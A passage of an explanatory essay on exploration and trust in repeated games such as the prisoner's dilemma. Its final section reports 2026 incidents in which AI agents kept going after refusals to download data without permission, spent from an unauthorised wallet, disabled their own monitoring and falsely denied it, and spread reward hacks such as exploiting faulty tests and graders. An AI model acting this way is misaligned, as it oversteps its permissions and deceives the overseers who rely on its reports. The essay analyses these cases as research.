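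If program A sends junk by accident, it loses its good standing. The next night A sends a good file and B sends junk, which the rule allows. A doesn't retaliate, and both cooperate from then on. Each program ends up 1 point worse off than it would have been without the slip. A program that defects deliberately and then accepts its punishment gains 2 points and then loses 3, so it has no reason to defect.

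Contrite tit-for-tat works only if both players agree about what happened. Suppose B wrongly records a good file from A as junk. B sends junk back, believing the punishment is justified, but A sees an unprovoked defection and punishes B in turn. B then sees another unprovoked defection by A, and they take turns retaliating just as two tit-for-tat players would.

Au and Nau point out that contrition is also less useful when a player can't tell whether noise changed its own move. An exploring learner can use contrition more easily than a player with faulty equipment, because it can record which of its moves were random.

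### Switching after a bad result

Win-stay, lose-shift needs no standings, and two players that follow it recover from a slip after one round of mutual defection. But the rule does badly against a constant defector. It cooperates and scores 0, switches to defecting and scores 1, then switches back. It averages half a point per round, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3.

Without slips, the defector therefore earns exactly as much as a cooperator would, but slips make defection the better choice. At a 1% slip rate, a constant defector averages 2.985 points against win-stay, lose-shift, while a partner that follows the same rule averages 2.95. This helps explain why Mahadew and Shock's two agents both learned to exploit the strategy once there was any noise.

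This table gives the long-run average when both players use the same rule, with unconditional cooperation for comparison. Generous tit-for-tat uses the highest safe forgiveness rate for each level of slips.

| Rule both players follow | 1% slips | 5% slips | 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | 2.97 | 2.84 | 2.67 |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | 2.98 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
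| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.60 |
| **Always cooperate** | 2.99 | 2.95 | 2.89 |

Contrite tit-for-tat comes closest to unconditional cooperation, provided that players always know when they have slipped and never misread each other's moves.

### Treating a break in a pattern as an accident

Au and Nau's program uses more of the partner's record. It sorts rounds into four situations, according to what each player did in the round before. If the partner has responded the same way several times in a row in one situation, the program treats that response as the partner's rule for that situation.

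When the partner breaks a rule, the program counts the violation but acts as if the rule still holds. If the partner returns to its usual response in that situation, the program resets the count. If the violations continue, it treats the partner as changed and revises its model. The best version allowed four violations before revising.

Waiting this long is useful because slips can come in clusters. At a 10% slip rate, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of containing two slips in a row and a 16% chance of containing three. The delay loses some points when the partner really has changed, but Au and Nau considered it worthwhile because they found cooperation hard to restore after it had collapsed.

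They entered nine versions in a 2005 competition with 165 programs and 10% noise. Seven finished in the top ten, and the best came third. The two programs ahead of it were helped by teams of programs that gave up points of their own. Against programs without such teams, the best version reached mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat, but its overall score was only about 5% higher, at 408 points against 388.

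Au and Nau attribute this success to most of the competing programs following clear patterns. The detector should therefore work well with an epsilon-greedy learner that has settled preferences. It should work less well with a softmax learner that values cooperating and defecting almost equally, because that learner has no fixed response from which to detect a deviation. In *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game*, Au, Kraus and Nau also tested the method in two games with different incentives.

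Au and Nau acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could exploit their program by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting without provocation. The hypocrite gains 2 points from each of these defections. Because the program can't distinguish them from noise, it doesn't punish them as long as the hypocrite returns to its usual behavior.

An observer that knew the normal rate of accidental defection could eventually identify a hypocrite by counting defections. Suppose an honest partner defects by accident in 5% of rounds, and a hypocrite adds deliberate defections that bring its rate to 10%. An observer that initially considered the two equally likely would need about 143 rounds on average to become 95% sure it faced the hypocrite. By then, the hypocrite would have gained about 14 points from its extra defections.

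### Waiting to see whether a change lasts

An observer may not see its partners' actions. In *Learning by Trial and Error*, Young (2008) gives the example of commuters, who affect one another's journey times but don't know which routes the others have chosen. In *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, Talebi (2013) calls a learning rule "completely uncoupled" if it uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs.

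Young's rule is of this kind. Each agent remembers a usual action and the payoff it expects from it, and has one of four moods:

- **Content:** The agent takes its usual action but occasionally tries another. It adopts the new action if the payoff is higher. If its payoff changes when it wasn't experimenting, it becomes watchful after a fall or hopeful after a rise.
- **Watchful:** The agent repeats its usual action. It becomes content again if its payoff recovers and discontent if the payoff is still low.
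- **Hopeful:** The agent also repeats its usual action. If the improvement lasts, it becomes content and expects the higher payoff from then on.
- **Discontent:** The agent tries actions at random until it becomes content with one, which happens by chance and can depend on how well the action pays.

Suppose a driver tries a different road for one day and slows everyone on it. A regular user of that road becomes watchful but takes it again the next day. If the first driver has gone back to their usual route, the regular user's journey returns to normal and nothing else changes. Young's agents wait one round before reacting, but he notes that any fixed number of rounds would work.

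Young proves that agents with this patience spend most of their time in a pure Nash equilibrium, where each player takes a definite action instead of choosing at random, if they experiment rarely enough. Making experiments rarer can bring that share of time as close to 100% as desired. The game must have at least one pure equilibrium, and if there are more than two players, any group must be able to affect the payoff of someone outside it.

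The proof compares how easily agents leave equilibrium with how easily they leave other situations. Outside equilibrium, at least one agent can improve its payoff by changing its action, so a single experiment can move the group. In equilibrium, an agent that experiments alone gains nothing and goes back to its usual action, and any watchful agents calm down. A lasting change requires two experiments at once or in close succession. If agents experiment 1% of the time, the chance of leaving is on the order of 1 in 100 outside equilibrium but 1 in 10,000 or less in equilibrium.

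Rose, Perlaza and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning*, applied a version of this method to radios choosing channels and power levels. They found that radios that experiment more reach equilibrium sooner but spend less of their time there.

*Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) changes the rule so that agents stop experimenting when they are content with the highest possible payoff. The paper proves that if some combination of actions gives every agent that payoff, the agents almost surely reach such a combination and stay there for good. In the earlier shared-folder game, two programs would eventually both open the folder and keep opening it. If no such combination exists, rare experimentation leads the agents to spend most of their time in the best equilibria, as measured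 by a total that rises with each agent's payoff.

Random changes in payoffs could keep these agents permanently watchful or hopeful. Taupin and colleagues therefore add a version in which agents repeat an action for several rounds, average the results and ignore small differences.

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor fit for all these versions. Its only single-round equilibrium is mutual defection, so by Young's theorem both agents will defect most of the time.

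A cheat can also exploit the waiting period. Suppose one of Young's agents expects 3 points from cooperating, and the cheat defects every other round. The agent becomes watchful after each defection and content again after the cooperative round that follows, so it never becomes discontent. It averages 1.5 points while the cheat averages 4. The cheat cooperates when the agent is watchful, and the agent doesn't experiment in that mood. It would have to experiment in two consecutive rounds to discover that defecting can earn it 5.

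### Keeping a running trust score

*In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proposes Emergent Trust Learning, which adds a trust score between −1 and 1 to an existing learner. The score rises after good outcomes, falls after bad ones, and is pulled towards its long-run average. Like Young's agents, these learners can work from their own outcomes alone. They tend to exploit what they have learned when trust is high and the situation looks stable, and to explore otherwise.

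In one test, four agents live on different floors of a tower, and a platform brings down just enough food for each to take one unit. Agents on the upper floors can take two and leave those below hungry, and the researchers reassign the floors at random after every round. The trust learners kept their success rate above 90%, while standard Q-learners never reached stable cooperation. When Chen and colleagues forced the trust learners to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, the learners needed about 3,000 episodes to get back above 90%.

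Chen and colleagues also ran an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament with matches of 500 rounds. The trust learner averaged more than 2.5 points in a larger share of its matches than any other strategy did. Its opponents included one that cooperated at first and later switched to defection. But they report no test with execution noise, and their list of opponents doesn't include a hypocrite that defects only occasionally.

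A hypocritical partner could be a problem. Suppose each cooperative round raises trust by 0.1 and each defection lowers it by 0.3, ignoring the pull towards the average. A partner that starts with full trust can then defect once every four rounds without any lasting loss of trust. If the learner kept cooperating, the partner would average 3.5 points per round.

The method may also spread exploration from one agent to another. While trust is fluctuating, the learner multiplies its exploration rate by 1.1 at each step, up to a maximum of 90%. The rate could rise from 10% to 90% in about 23 steps, but would need about 440 steps of steady trust to fall back to 10%. If two such learners played each other, one agent's random trials could make the other's trust fluctuate, so that it explored more and made the first agent's trust fluctuate too.

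### What the observer has to know

The rules differ in how much information they need and in whether an occasional deliberate defection pays:

| Rule | What the observer must know | Does occasional cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | Partner's last action | No |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | Partner's last action, and the payoffs for setting a safe rate | Not below the safe rate |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | Both players' standings, including its own slips | No |
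| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | Its own last action and payoff | Breaks even without slips, can pay with them |
| **Au and Nau's detector** | Partner's record of responses | Yes, if defections are isolated |
| **Mahadew and Shock's hidden-intention agent** | Noise rate and partner's record | Possibly, within the number of defections it forgives |
| **Young's moods** | Its own actions and payoffs | Yes, every other round |
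| **Emergent Trust Learning** | Its own outcomes | Possibly, depending on the settings |

The "no" entries assume that the relationship is likely to continue. If the chance of another round is below two in three, even certain retaliation in that round is too weak to deter a defection.

More information doesn't necessarily protect an observer from abuse. Au and Nau's detector uses far more of the partner's record than generous tit-for-tat does, but a hypocrite can exploit it more easily. Generous tit-for-tat is safer because it punishes every defection with the same probability, whatever the cause, but this means honest explorers risk punishment too.

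Rules that ignore isolated departures work better when an agent gains nothing by disturbing others. A radio that tries an occupied channel usually gets a worse signal, so its neighbours can safely wait for it to leave. A program that sends junk to a cooperative partner gains from it immediately, so the same patience would invite abuse.

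## How can a learner explore without being misread?

The rules in the previous section are for observers to follow. A learner can also help observers read it correctly by changing how often and when it explores, what it tells others, and where it runs its trials. Each change makes learning slower or less complete.

### Exploring less when there is more to lose

Li and colleagues tested whether cooperation rises when trusted agents explore less than distrusted ones. In their model, 40,000 Q-learners on a 200-by-200 grid each play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. An agent scores 1 point for mutual cooperation, 1.6 in most runs for defecting on a cooperator, and 0 otherwise.

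Reputations run from 0 to 100 and start at 50. Under one version of the asymmetric rule, an agent's reputation changes like this after each action:

| | Reputation below 50 | Reputation of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | +3 | +1 |
| **Defects** | −1 | −3 |

An agent in good standing that defects once as a trial needs three cooperative rounds to win back what it lost. An agent in poor standing can make up for three defections with one cooperative trial.

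Reputation also determines how much an agent explores:

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon_0^{\,1+\tanh\left(\eta\,\frac{R_i-\bar R_i}{100}\right)}$$

Here ε₀ is the baseline exploration rate, R_i is the agent's reputation and R̄_i is the average reputation of its neighbours. The bias η controls how strongly the difference matters, and tanh is a function that keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. With a baseline of 0.1 and a bias of 1, the formula gives:

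| Agent's reputation | Exploration rate | Average rounds between departures from its preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points above its neighbours' | 0.03 | 58 |
| Equal to its neighbours' | 0.10 | 20 |
| 50 points below its neighbours' | 0.29 | 7 |

Cooperation rose when agents with poor reputations explored more than those with good ones, and fell when the researchers reversed this. The asymmetric reputation rule also raised cooperation, and combining the two raised it more than either did alone.

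In the main runs, reputation had a 60% weight in the agents' reward, so a defection lowered an agent's reward even if nobody reacted. When Li and colleagues removed reputation from the reward, the adaptive rule still produced more cooperation than a fixed exploration rate did.

Part of that benefit may be simple arithmetic. Suppose half the agents prefer to cooperate, half prefer to defect, and the cooperators have the better reputations, as in the table's top and bottom rows. If everyone explored 10% of the time, half of all actions would be cooperative. Under the adaptive rule, 56% would be, without any learning. The agents also choose each action based only on their own last action, so they can't misread a neighbour. The model supports the idea that adaptive exploration can raise cooperation, but it doesn't test whether observers would judge the explorers more accurately.

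Even when exploration is adaptive, the baseline rate can still reduce cooperation. When Li and colleagues raised the rate, cooperation first increased slightly because occasional trials corrected early mistakes. At intermediate rates, cooperation dropped sharply because random defections broke up cooperative neighbourhoods. It returned to about 50% at the highest rates, but only because agents were choosing almost at random. The asymmetric reputation rule made the drop smaller and delayed it.

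Under this rule, the most trusted agents learn most slowly. An agent whose reputation is 50 points above its neighbours' tries its less favoured action about a third as often as it would at the baseline rate. Reputation thus makes agents conservative, much as career concerns did with human experts. Rarer trials can also look worse. If an observer is trying to tell the explorer from a hostile program that sends junk 95% of the time, one junk file divides the odds in the explorer's favour by 19 at the baseline rate and by 55 at the lower rate.

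### Exploring at agreed times

Learners that explore at the same time also make it harder for one another to learn. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) explains that if they all use Q-learning with an epsilon-greedy rule, each faces an environment that keeps changing, and their estimates may never settle. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) addresses this by dividing time into long phases. An agent updates its estimates after every round but can change its usual behavior only when a phase ends. Within a phase, it departs from that behavior at random with a fixed probability.

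The agents still explore throughout each phase, so the schedule covers only lasting changes. An observer who knows the schedule can treat an odd action in the middle of a phase as a one-off. In the file swap, a partner that assumed a 10% chance each night of the program turning hostile lost most of its trust after one junk file, despite forty good ones. If it could rely on a schedule, it could set that chance to zero until the phase ended, and the forty good files would count in full.

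Agents can still interfere with each other when they change behavior at the same time. Suppose two programs want to upload at different hours but have both chosen midnight. If both switch to noon, they clash again. Arslan and Yüksel therefore have each agent sometimes keep its old behavior even after finding something better. If each program does this 20% of the time, exactly one of them switches in 32% of phases, and they separate after about three phases on average.

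Arslan and Yüksel prove that such learners reach an equilibrium in games where agents can always get to one by improving their strategies one agent at a time. These games include those played by teams with a shared goal, and also the single-round prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma's equilibrium is mutual defection, so a schedule won't produce cooperation by itself.

Agents do not need to start and end their phases together, according to *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023), but the phases have to be long. They lasted 5,000 to 15,000 rounds in that paper's simulations, so an agent had only about a hundred chances to change its behavior in a million rounds.

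Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, gave trials a phase of their own. Their agents have moods, as in Young's rule, and go through three phases of equal length:

1. **Evaluation:** Every agent follows its usual strategy and measures its average payoff.
2. **Trial:** A content agent usually carries on as before but occasionally tries something else for the whole phase. A discontent agent picks a strategy at random.
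3. **Acceptance:** A content agent keeps the new strategy only if it did clearly better, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

A content agent that didn't experiment compares its payoff in the acceptance phase with its payoff in the evaluation phase. It ignores any loss during the trial phase, so a neighbour's experiment can't upset it unless the neighbour keeps the change.

A cheat could exploit this by defecting in every trial phase and cooperating in the other two phases. With the conventional payoffs, it would average 3.67 points a round, while its partner would average 2. The phases are also very long. If agents ignore payoff differences smaller than a tenth of the full range, the paper's formula makes each phase longer than 100,000 rounds for two agents and 10 billion for three.

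### Announcing a trial

A program could label a junk file as a trial. But if partners forgave every labelled file, a cheat would use the same label and gain 2 points each time. Once cheats used it as often as honest explorers, the label would not help partners tell them apart.

Announcing the trial in advance reduces what a cheat can gain, but it also spoils the experiment, because a partner that expects junk will send junk back. The program then scores 1 instead of 5 and learns only what defection earns against a partner that has been warned.

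Even a truthful announcement may have a limited effect. The robot that explained its detour recovered only about a third of its lost competence rating. Information about the exploration rate reliably helped the shared network only when combined with a second signal.

A cost can make an announcement credible if honest explorers are more willing to pay it. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) models a firm that can apologise after a bad result. If apologising is free, good and bad firms both do it. A cost can separate them if, for example, good firms gain more from keeping the customer. Suppose forgiveness is worth 2 points a night for 20 nights to an honest explorer, or 40 points in total. A cheat that will soon be exposed would gain 4 points a night for three nights, or 12 in total. If the announcement costs 15 points, only the honest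 explorer gains by making it.

Halperin and colleagues tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had arrived late. An emailed apology alone had no significant effect on their spending over the next week. A basic apology with a $5 coupon raised spending by about 1.5%, after subtracting the coupon's value. The coupon alone did equally well that week, but after four weeks its effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

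After a third late ride, customers who received another apology, with a coupon, spent less than those who received none. Halperin and colleagues suggest that an apology implies a promise to do better, which the next late ride breaks. A learner that intends to keep exploring should therefore not imply that each trial is the last. It could instead tell partners how often to expect trials.

### Paying for the harm

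Compensation costs the payer something and also repairs some of the damage. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of a repeated game in which players could agree to cooperate and had to pay a penalty if they broke the agreement. A player that defected, whether by mistake or on purpose, could keep the agreement in force by paying its partner less than the penalty. The most successful strategies spread because players copied them.

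Players that cooperated, paid for their mistakes and forgave others did best when the payment was more than the cost of cooperating but less than the penalty for breaking the agreement. When the payment was less than the cost of cooperating, players that defected on purpose and paid each time took over. When about 10% of moves were mistakes, apology and forgiveness raised cooperation considerably if the payment was high enough and lowered it otherwise.

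With the conventional payoffs, a program that sends junk to a cooperative partner earns 5 points instead of 3, and the partner gets 0 instead of 3. If the program then gives the partner 3 points, the partner is no worse off and the program keeps 2, which is 1 less than it would have earned by cooperating. A cheat has no reason to send junk and then compensate the partner. An honest learner that does so once in forty rounds loses only 0.025 points a round on average.

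The program should count the payment as part of the trial's result. In the first section's example, a random defection raised the program's estimate for defecting from 2 to 3.5 and started a habit. If the program records 2 points instead of 5, the estimate stays at 2.

A payment may still fail to restore cooperation. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told pairs of identical language models how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let them apologise and offer compensation, and then asked for their next moves. The table covers cases where one model had defected on the other and offered compensation:

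| Model | Offered compensation | Both cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Claude's pairs cooperated more often after an apology without compensation, in 9 of 16 cases. The models chose whether to pay, so these figures can't show what compensation caused. The experiment also ended after the next move, which left little reason to rebuild a relationship. But the figures show that observers can't assume cooperation will follow a payment, even between copies of the same model.

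### Letting partners check the draw

The next two arrangements are proposals, not published results. They would limit how much a cheat could gain from pretending to explore.

In the first, the program and its partner generate the random draw together:

1. Before the exchange, the program picks a long random number between 0 and 1 and sends its partner a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint commits the program to the number without revealing it.
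2. The partner replies with a random number of its own.
3. The program adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. If the result is below 0.025, it sends junk. Otherwise it sends a good file.
4. After the exchange, the program reveals its number, and the partner checks the fingerprint and the sum.

Neither side can control the draw, and the partner learns the result too late to react to it. Junk on a night the draw didn't permit it would be a proven violation. A cheat could still exploit the permitted junk nights, but would gain only 0.05 points a night on average. In the laboratory games, showing people their partner's intended moves restored most of the cooperation lost to slips, and a checkable draw would give programs similar information.

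This works only for random trials. The timing of a deliberate experiment depends on the learner's estimates, so a partner would need the learner's data and code to check it. Even after verifying a random draw, the partner can't tell from it whether the learner will make a habit of what it discovers.

The other arrangement is an allowance, under which a partner could record announced trials and forgive up to three in every hundred rounds without checking whether they were genuine. A cheat that used the full allowance would gain only 6 points per hundred rounds. An honest learner that sends junk in 2.5% of rounds would otherwise exceed the allowance in about a quarter of hundred-round periods, so it would have to postpone some trials.

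### Learning somewhere else

A learner can also keep its trials out of its partners' sight. HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, describe agents that always take the action they currently think best but privately calculate what would have happened if they had done something else. The reward for an alternative action is

$$C_i=G(\text{alternative action by agent }i)-G(\text{what everyone actually did}),$$

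where G measures how well the whole group performed. In one test, 1,000 agents had to keep the sum of their actions close to a target. With these private trials, they performed about five times as well as agents using the next best method.

In *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2015), agents that learned while exploring 10% of the time later performed best when about 10% of them were still acting at random. They had adapted to one another's exploration and did worse when it stopped.

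Private calculation requires an accurate formula for G, which agents rarely have. Colby and colleagues let each agent estimate the formula from its own actions and a broadcast group score, and reached up to 95% of the original method's performance. In the simplest version, though, an agent updates its estimate only for the action it took, so it has no evidence about actions it has never taken.

The formula also holds everyone else's actions fixed, so it leaves out how they would respond. In the file swap, two good files earn the pair 6 points in total and one junk file lowers that to 5, so a program that maximizes the total would correctly prefer good files. A program that maximizes only its own payoff would calculate 5 points for junk against 3 for a good file and leave out any retaliation the next night, so private trials could teach it to defect. Records of past exchanges have a similar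 gap if nobody in them ever sent junk to this partner.

Asking first is safer when a trial could do permanent damage. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply these payoffs to get the overall chance. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand rounds. They prove that in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

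*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic rule, which is that the agent acts alone if the situation is close to relevant ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. Asking takes up the mentor's time, and the agent learns what the mentor would do, which may not be the best possible action. If the mentor is also the partner, asking has the same drawback as announcing a trial in advance, because the partner may respond differently once it knows.

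For the trials that remain, a learner can choose ones it can undo. The program could send a junk file early in the evening and replace it before its partner needs a good one. But it would learn little about what happens when the partner depends on the file. Replacing the file also may not change the observer's judgment. If partners trusted the program because they thought it might be a type that never sends junk, even a junk file it later replaced would rule that type out.

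### When a private trial comes to light

Hiding trials can create suspicion if someone discovers them later. Suppose honest programs hide their trials 20% of the time and hostile ones 80% of the time. Discovering a hidden trial then quadruples the odds that the program is hostile, even if the trial harmed nobody.

Observers may distrust a program that has simulated betraying its partner a thousand times, even if it never sent a junk file, because the simulations worked out in detail what betrayal would gain. No experiment described so far tested this reaction to a learning program, but people were trusted less when they checked the cost before helping, which gives some reason to expect it.

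The program could tell partners from the start that it runs simulations and let them inspect the logs. It would then no longer be hiding the simulations, but partners might still object to what it was trying to find out. They should worry less if the logs show that it tested how to recover from an accidental junk file than if they show that it searched for how many junk files partners would tolerate.

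## What does this mean for AI agents at work among people and other agents?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a model such as GPT or Claude to carry out tasks with software tools. It explores mainly during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times. The attempts differ because the model picks each word or command at random, usually with probabilities set by the softmax rule from the first section. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

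After release, a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed, so the learning mostly stops. The random draws usually continue, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. An agent also tries alternatives when something blocks it. If a file won't open in one program, it may try another without knowing whether that will work. It can use what it finds for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation starts without that knowledge unless the agent left notes.

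If a model with fixed weights takes some action in one task out of a thousand, it will keep doing so at that rate in similar circumstances until the developer changes it, so its randomness is part of its type. An observer can't hope that it will learn from a bad trial or explore less as it matures, as a Q-learner might.

Punishing such an agent achieves little. A rebuke may change how it behaves for the rest of a conversation, but it won't change the model unless the developer later trains on that conversation. People who work with these agents can do more by choosing carefully which models to rely on.

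### Many copies with one disposition

In most of the game theory above, each player has its own type, so a partner who distrusts one program can look for another. Copies of a language model share weights. If they also have the same instructions and tools, they have the same type, so one copy's action is evidence about all of them.

In the earlier example, one junk file cut a partner's confidence that it was dealing with a cooperative explorer rather than an opportunist from 90% to 69%. With a language model, that drop applies to every copy, so switching to another copy doesn't protect the partner.

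Agents that share a type can also earn trust faster. The explorer needed about 31 nights to prove itself to one partner. Thirty-one copies with different partners could provide as much evidence in one night, if the partners pooled their records and the copies' random draws were independent. Independence is a strong assumption, since copies that meet the same misleading document may all go wrong together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson lists this among the main lessons of the past year and warns that misalignment arising from an agent's context might "dangerously correlate across instances".

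When an agent runs as many copies, an observer learns almost nothing from hearing that one of them lapsed. If 1,000 copies each send one file tonight, about 50 of the files will be junk if the agent is a cooperative explorer, and about 200 if it is an opportunist. At least one junk file is practically certain either way, so hearing that "a copy sent junk" shouldn't change the observer's odds. The observer needs to know how many copies sent junk and how many copies there were.

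Scale also makes a spotless reputation nearly impossible to keep. A model that lapses in one task out of 10,000 and does a million tasks a day will lapse about 100 times daily. Observers who trusted it because they thought it might be a type that never lapses would lose that trust within the first day.

### When a rewarded trial becomes policy

Rogero explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that training reinforces whatever scores well, and that most scores are only proxies for what people want. A model can therefore learn reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend.

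Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its early attempts. The grader doesn't notice and gives those attempts high scores, and each round of training raises the odds of the shortcut by half. After twelve rounds, the model takes the shortcut more than half the time. The first shortcut may have been chance exploration, but the released model has learned to take it, so "it was only exploring" no longer describes the model people are using.

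The file-swapping program in the first section formed its habit where its partner could see it and respond, but a language model forms most of its habits before outsiders use it. Only the developer has the records that could show whether a grader kept rewarding a shortcut.

### Attributing the 2026 incidents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents ignored instructions or did things nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes several. In one, a government website rejected an agent's request, and the agent kept trying until it had downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. In another, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it.

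The first section listed four causes of an odd action: a slip, a random trial, a deliberate experiment and settled intent. A slip is a poor explanation here, because both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they should proceed, and then did. A single random trial doesn't easily explain why an agent keeps going after a refusal. The remaining explanations are a deliberate search for something that would work, or a settled tendency to put the task ahead of permission.

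Those two explanations overlap more for a language model than they did for the program in the file swap. An agent may not know whether its next attempt will succeed, so the attempt is an experiment. But if the agent reliably looks for a way around refusals, that searching is itself a disposition. An observer needs to know what makes the agent stop searching in order to predict what it will do next time.

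The training history might help, but it is ambiguous. According to Forlini, the automated grader for the hospital-data task did not consistently flag the behavior as a problem, and marked some responses correct and others incorrect. Forlini also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on a separate incident in July, in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Bengio thinks there is reason to believe that earlier training had rewarded successful cheating, and says that when a grader misses a cheat, such cheats "become more likely next time". This is a plausible inference rather than a finding from OpenAI's training records.

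Outsiders can't tell from nineteen cases how common the behavior is, because they don't know how many comparable tasks the agents carried out. The count is probably too low, because OpenAI learned of three of the four newest cases, all from June, only in August or September.

Two later cases are harder to interpret. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 3, an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had been told earlier not to send messages, and it treated that instruction as a reason to switch off the alerts, though the instruction concerned a different step. In a case discovered on October 6, another agent removed the monitoring from a program it was migrating so that the program would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

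OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes the alternative as a tendency to evade monitoring, and adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

Under either explanation, an agent would weaken a monitor when doing so seemed to help with its task, so the two removals do little to show which explanation is right. The false denial is more informative, because an agent that wanted to avoid monitoring would have a reason to hide what it had done. If such an agent would deny it half the time, and an overzealous one would do so 10% of the time by misreporting its own work, then the denial multiplies the odds of evasion by five. An observer who had put the chance of evasion at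 5% should raise it to about 21%. That is a serious worry, but the innocent explanation is still more likely. These rates are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI has a good way to estimate the real ones.

A better test would give agents a chance to weaken a monitor when doing so would not help with the task. An agent that was only overzealous about the task would have no reason to weaken it. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

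### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents can also learn from what another agent tries, even if none of their weights change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that merely satisfied the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

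Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed what teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Other models differed in how readily they cheated:

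| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| **One** | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| **Three** | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But observers can't reliably tell from the developer's name whether a model will cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

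Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view seems to conflict with its 7% rate when alone. An earlier experiment may explain the difference, because in it one sentence about how code was accepted was enough to change the behavior of identical copies. Vaid told some lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Of the team agents who saw an empty record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

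One copy's action is good evidence about other copies only in similar situations. An agent's clean record when working alone is weak evidence of what its copies will do in a team, and vice versa. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

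The agents' new habits were mostly temporary. When the conversation continued, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If an agent picks up a bad habit, a user may therefore be able to remove most of it by starting a new conversation, which wouldn't work if training had rewarded the habit.

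Observers' reactions also affected the spread. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that a cheat in the record shows other agents a working method and makes cheating seem permitted, and that a rejection removes only the apparent permission.

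Warnings from honest agents worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. In another, 82% cheated after a warning if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if it didn't. An observer who wants to forgive an agent for trying something should avoid labelling the result acceptable, because other agents may read the label as permission.

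Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but agents can also find one themselves. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems. They correctly solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. One agent then discovered a flaw in the automatic grader, the method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. DeepMind says some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

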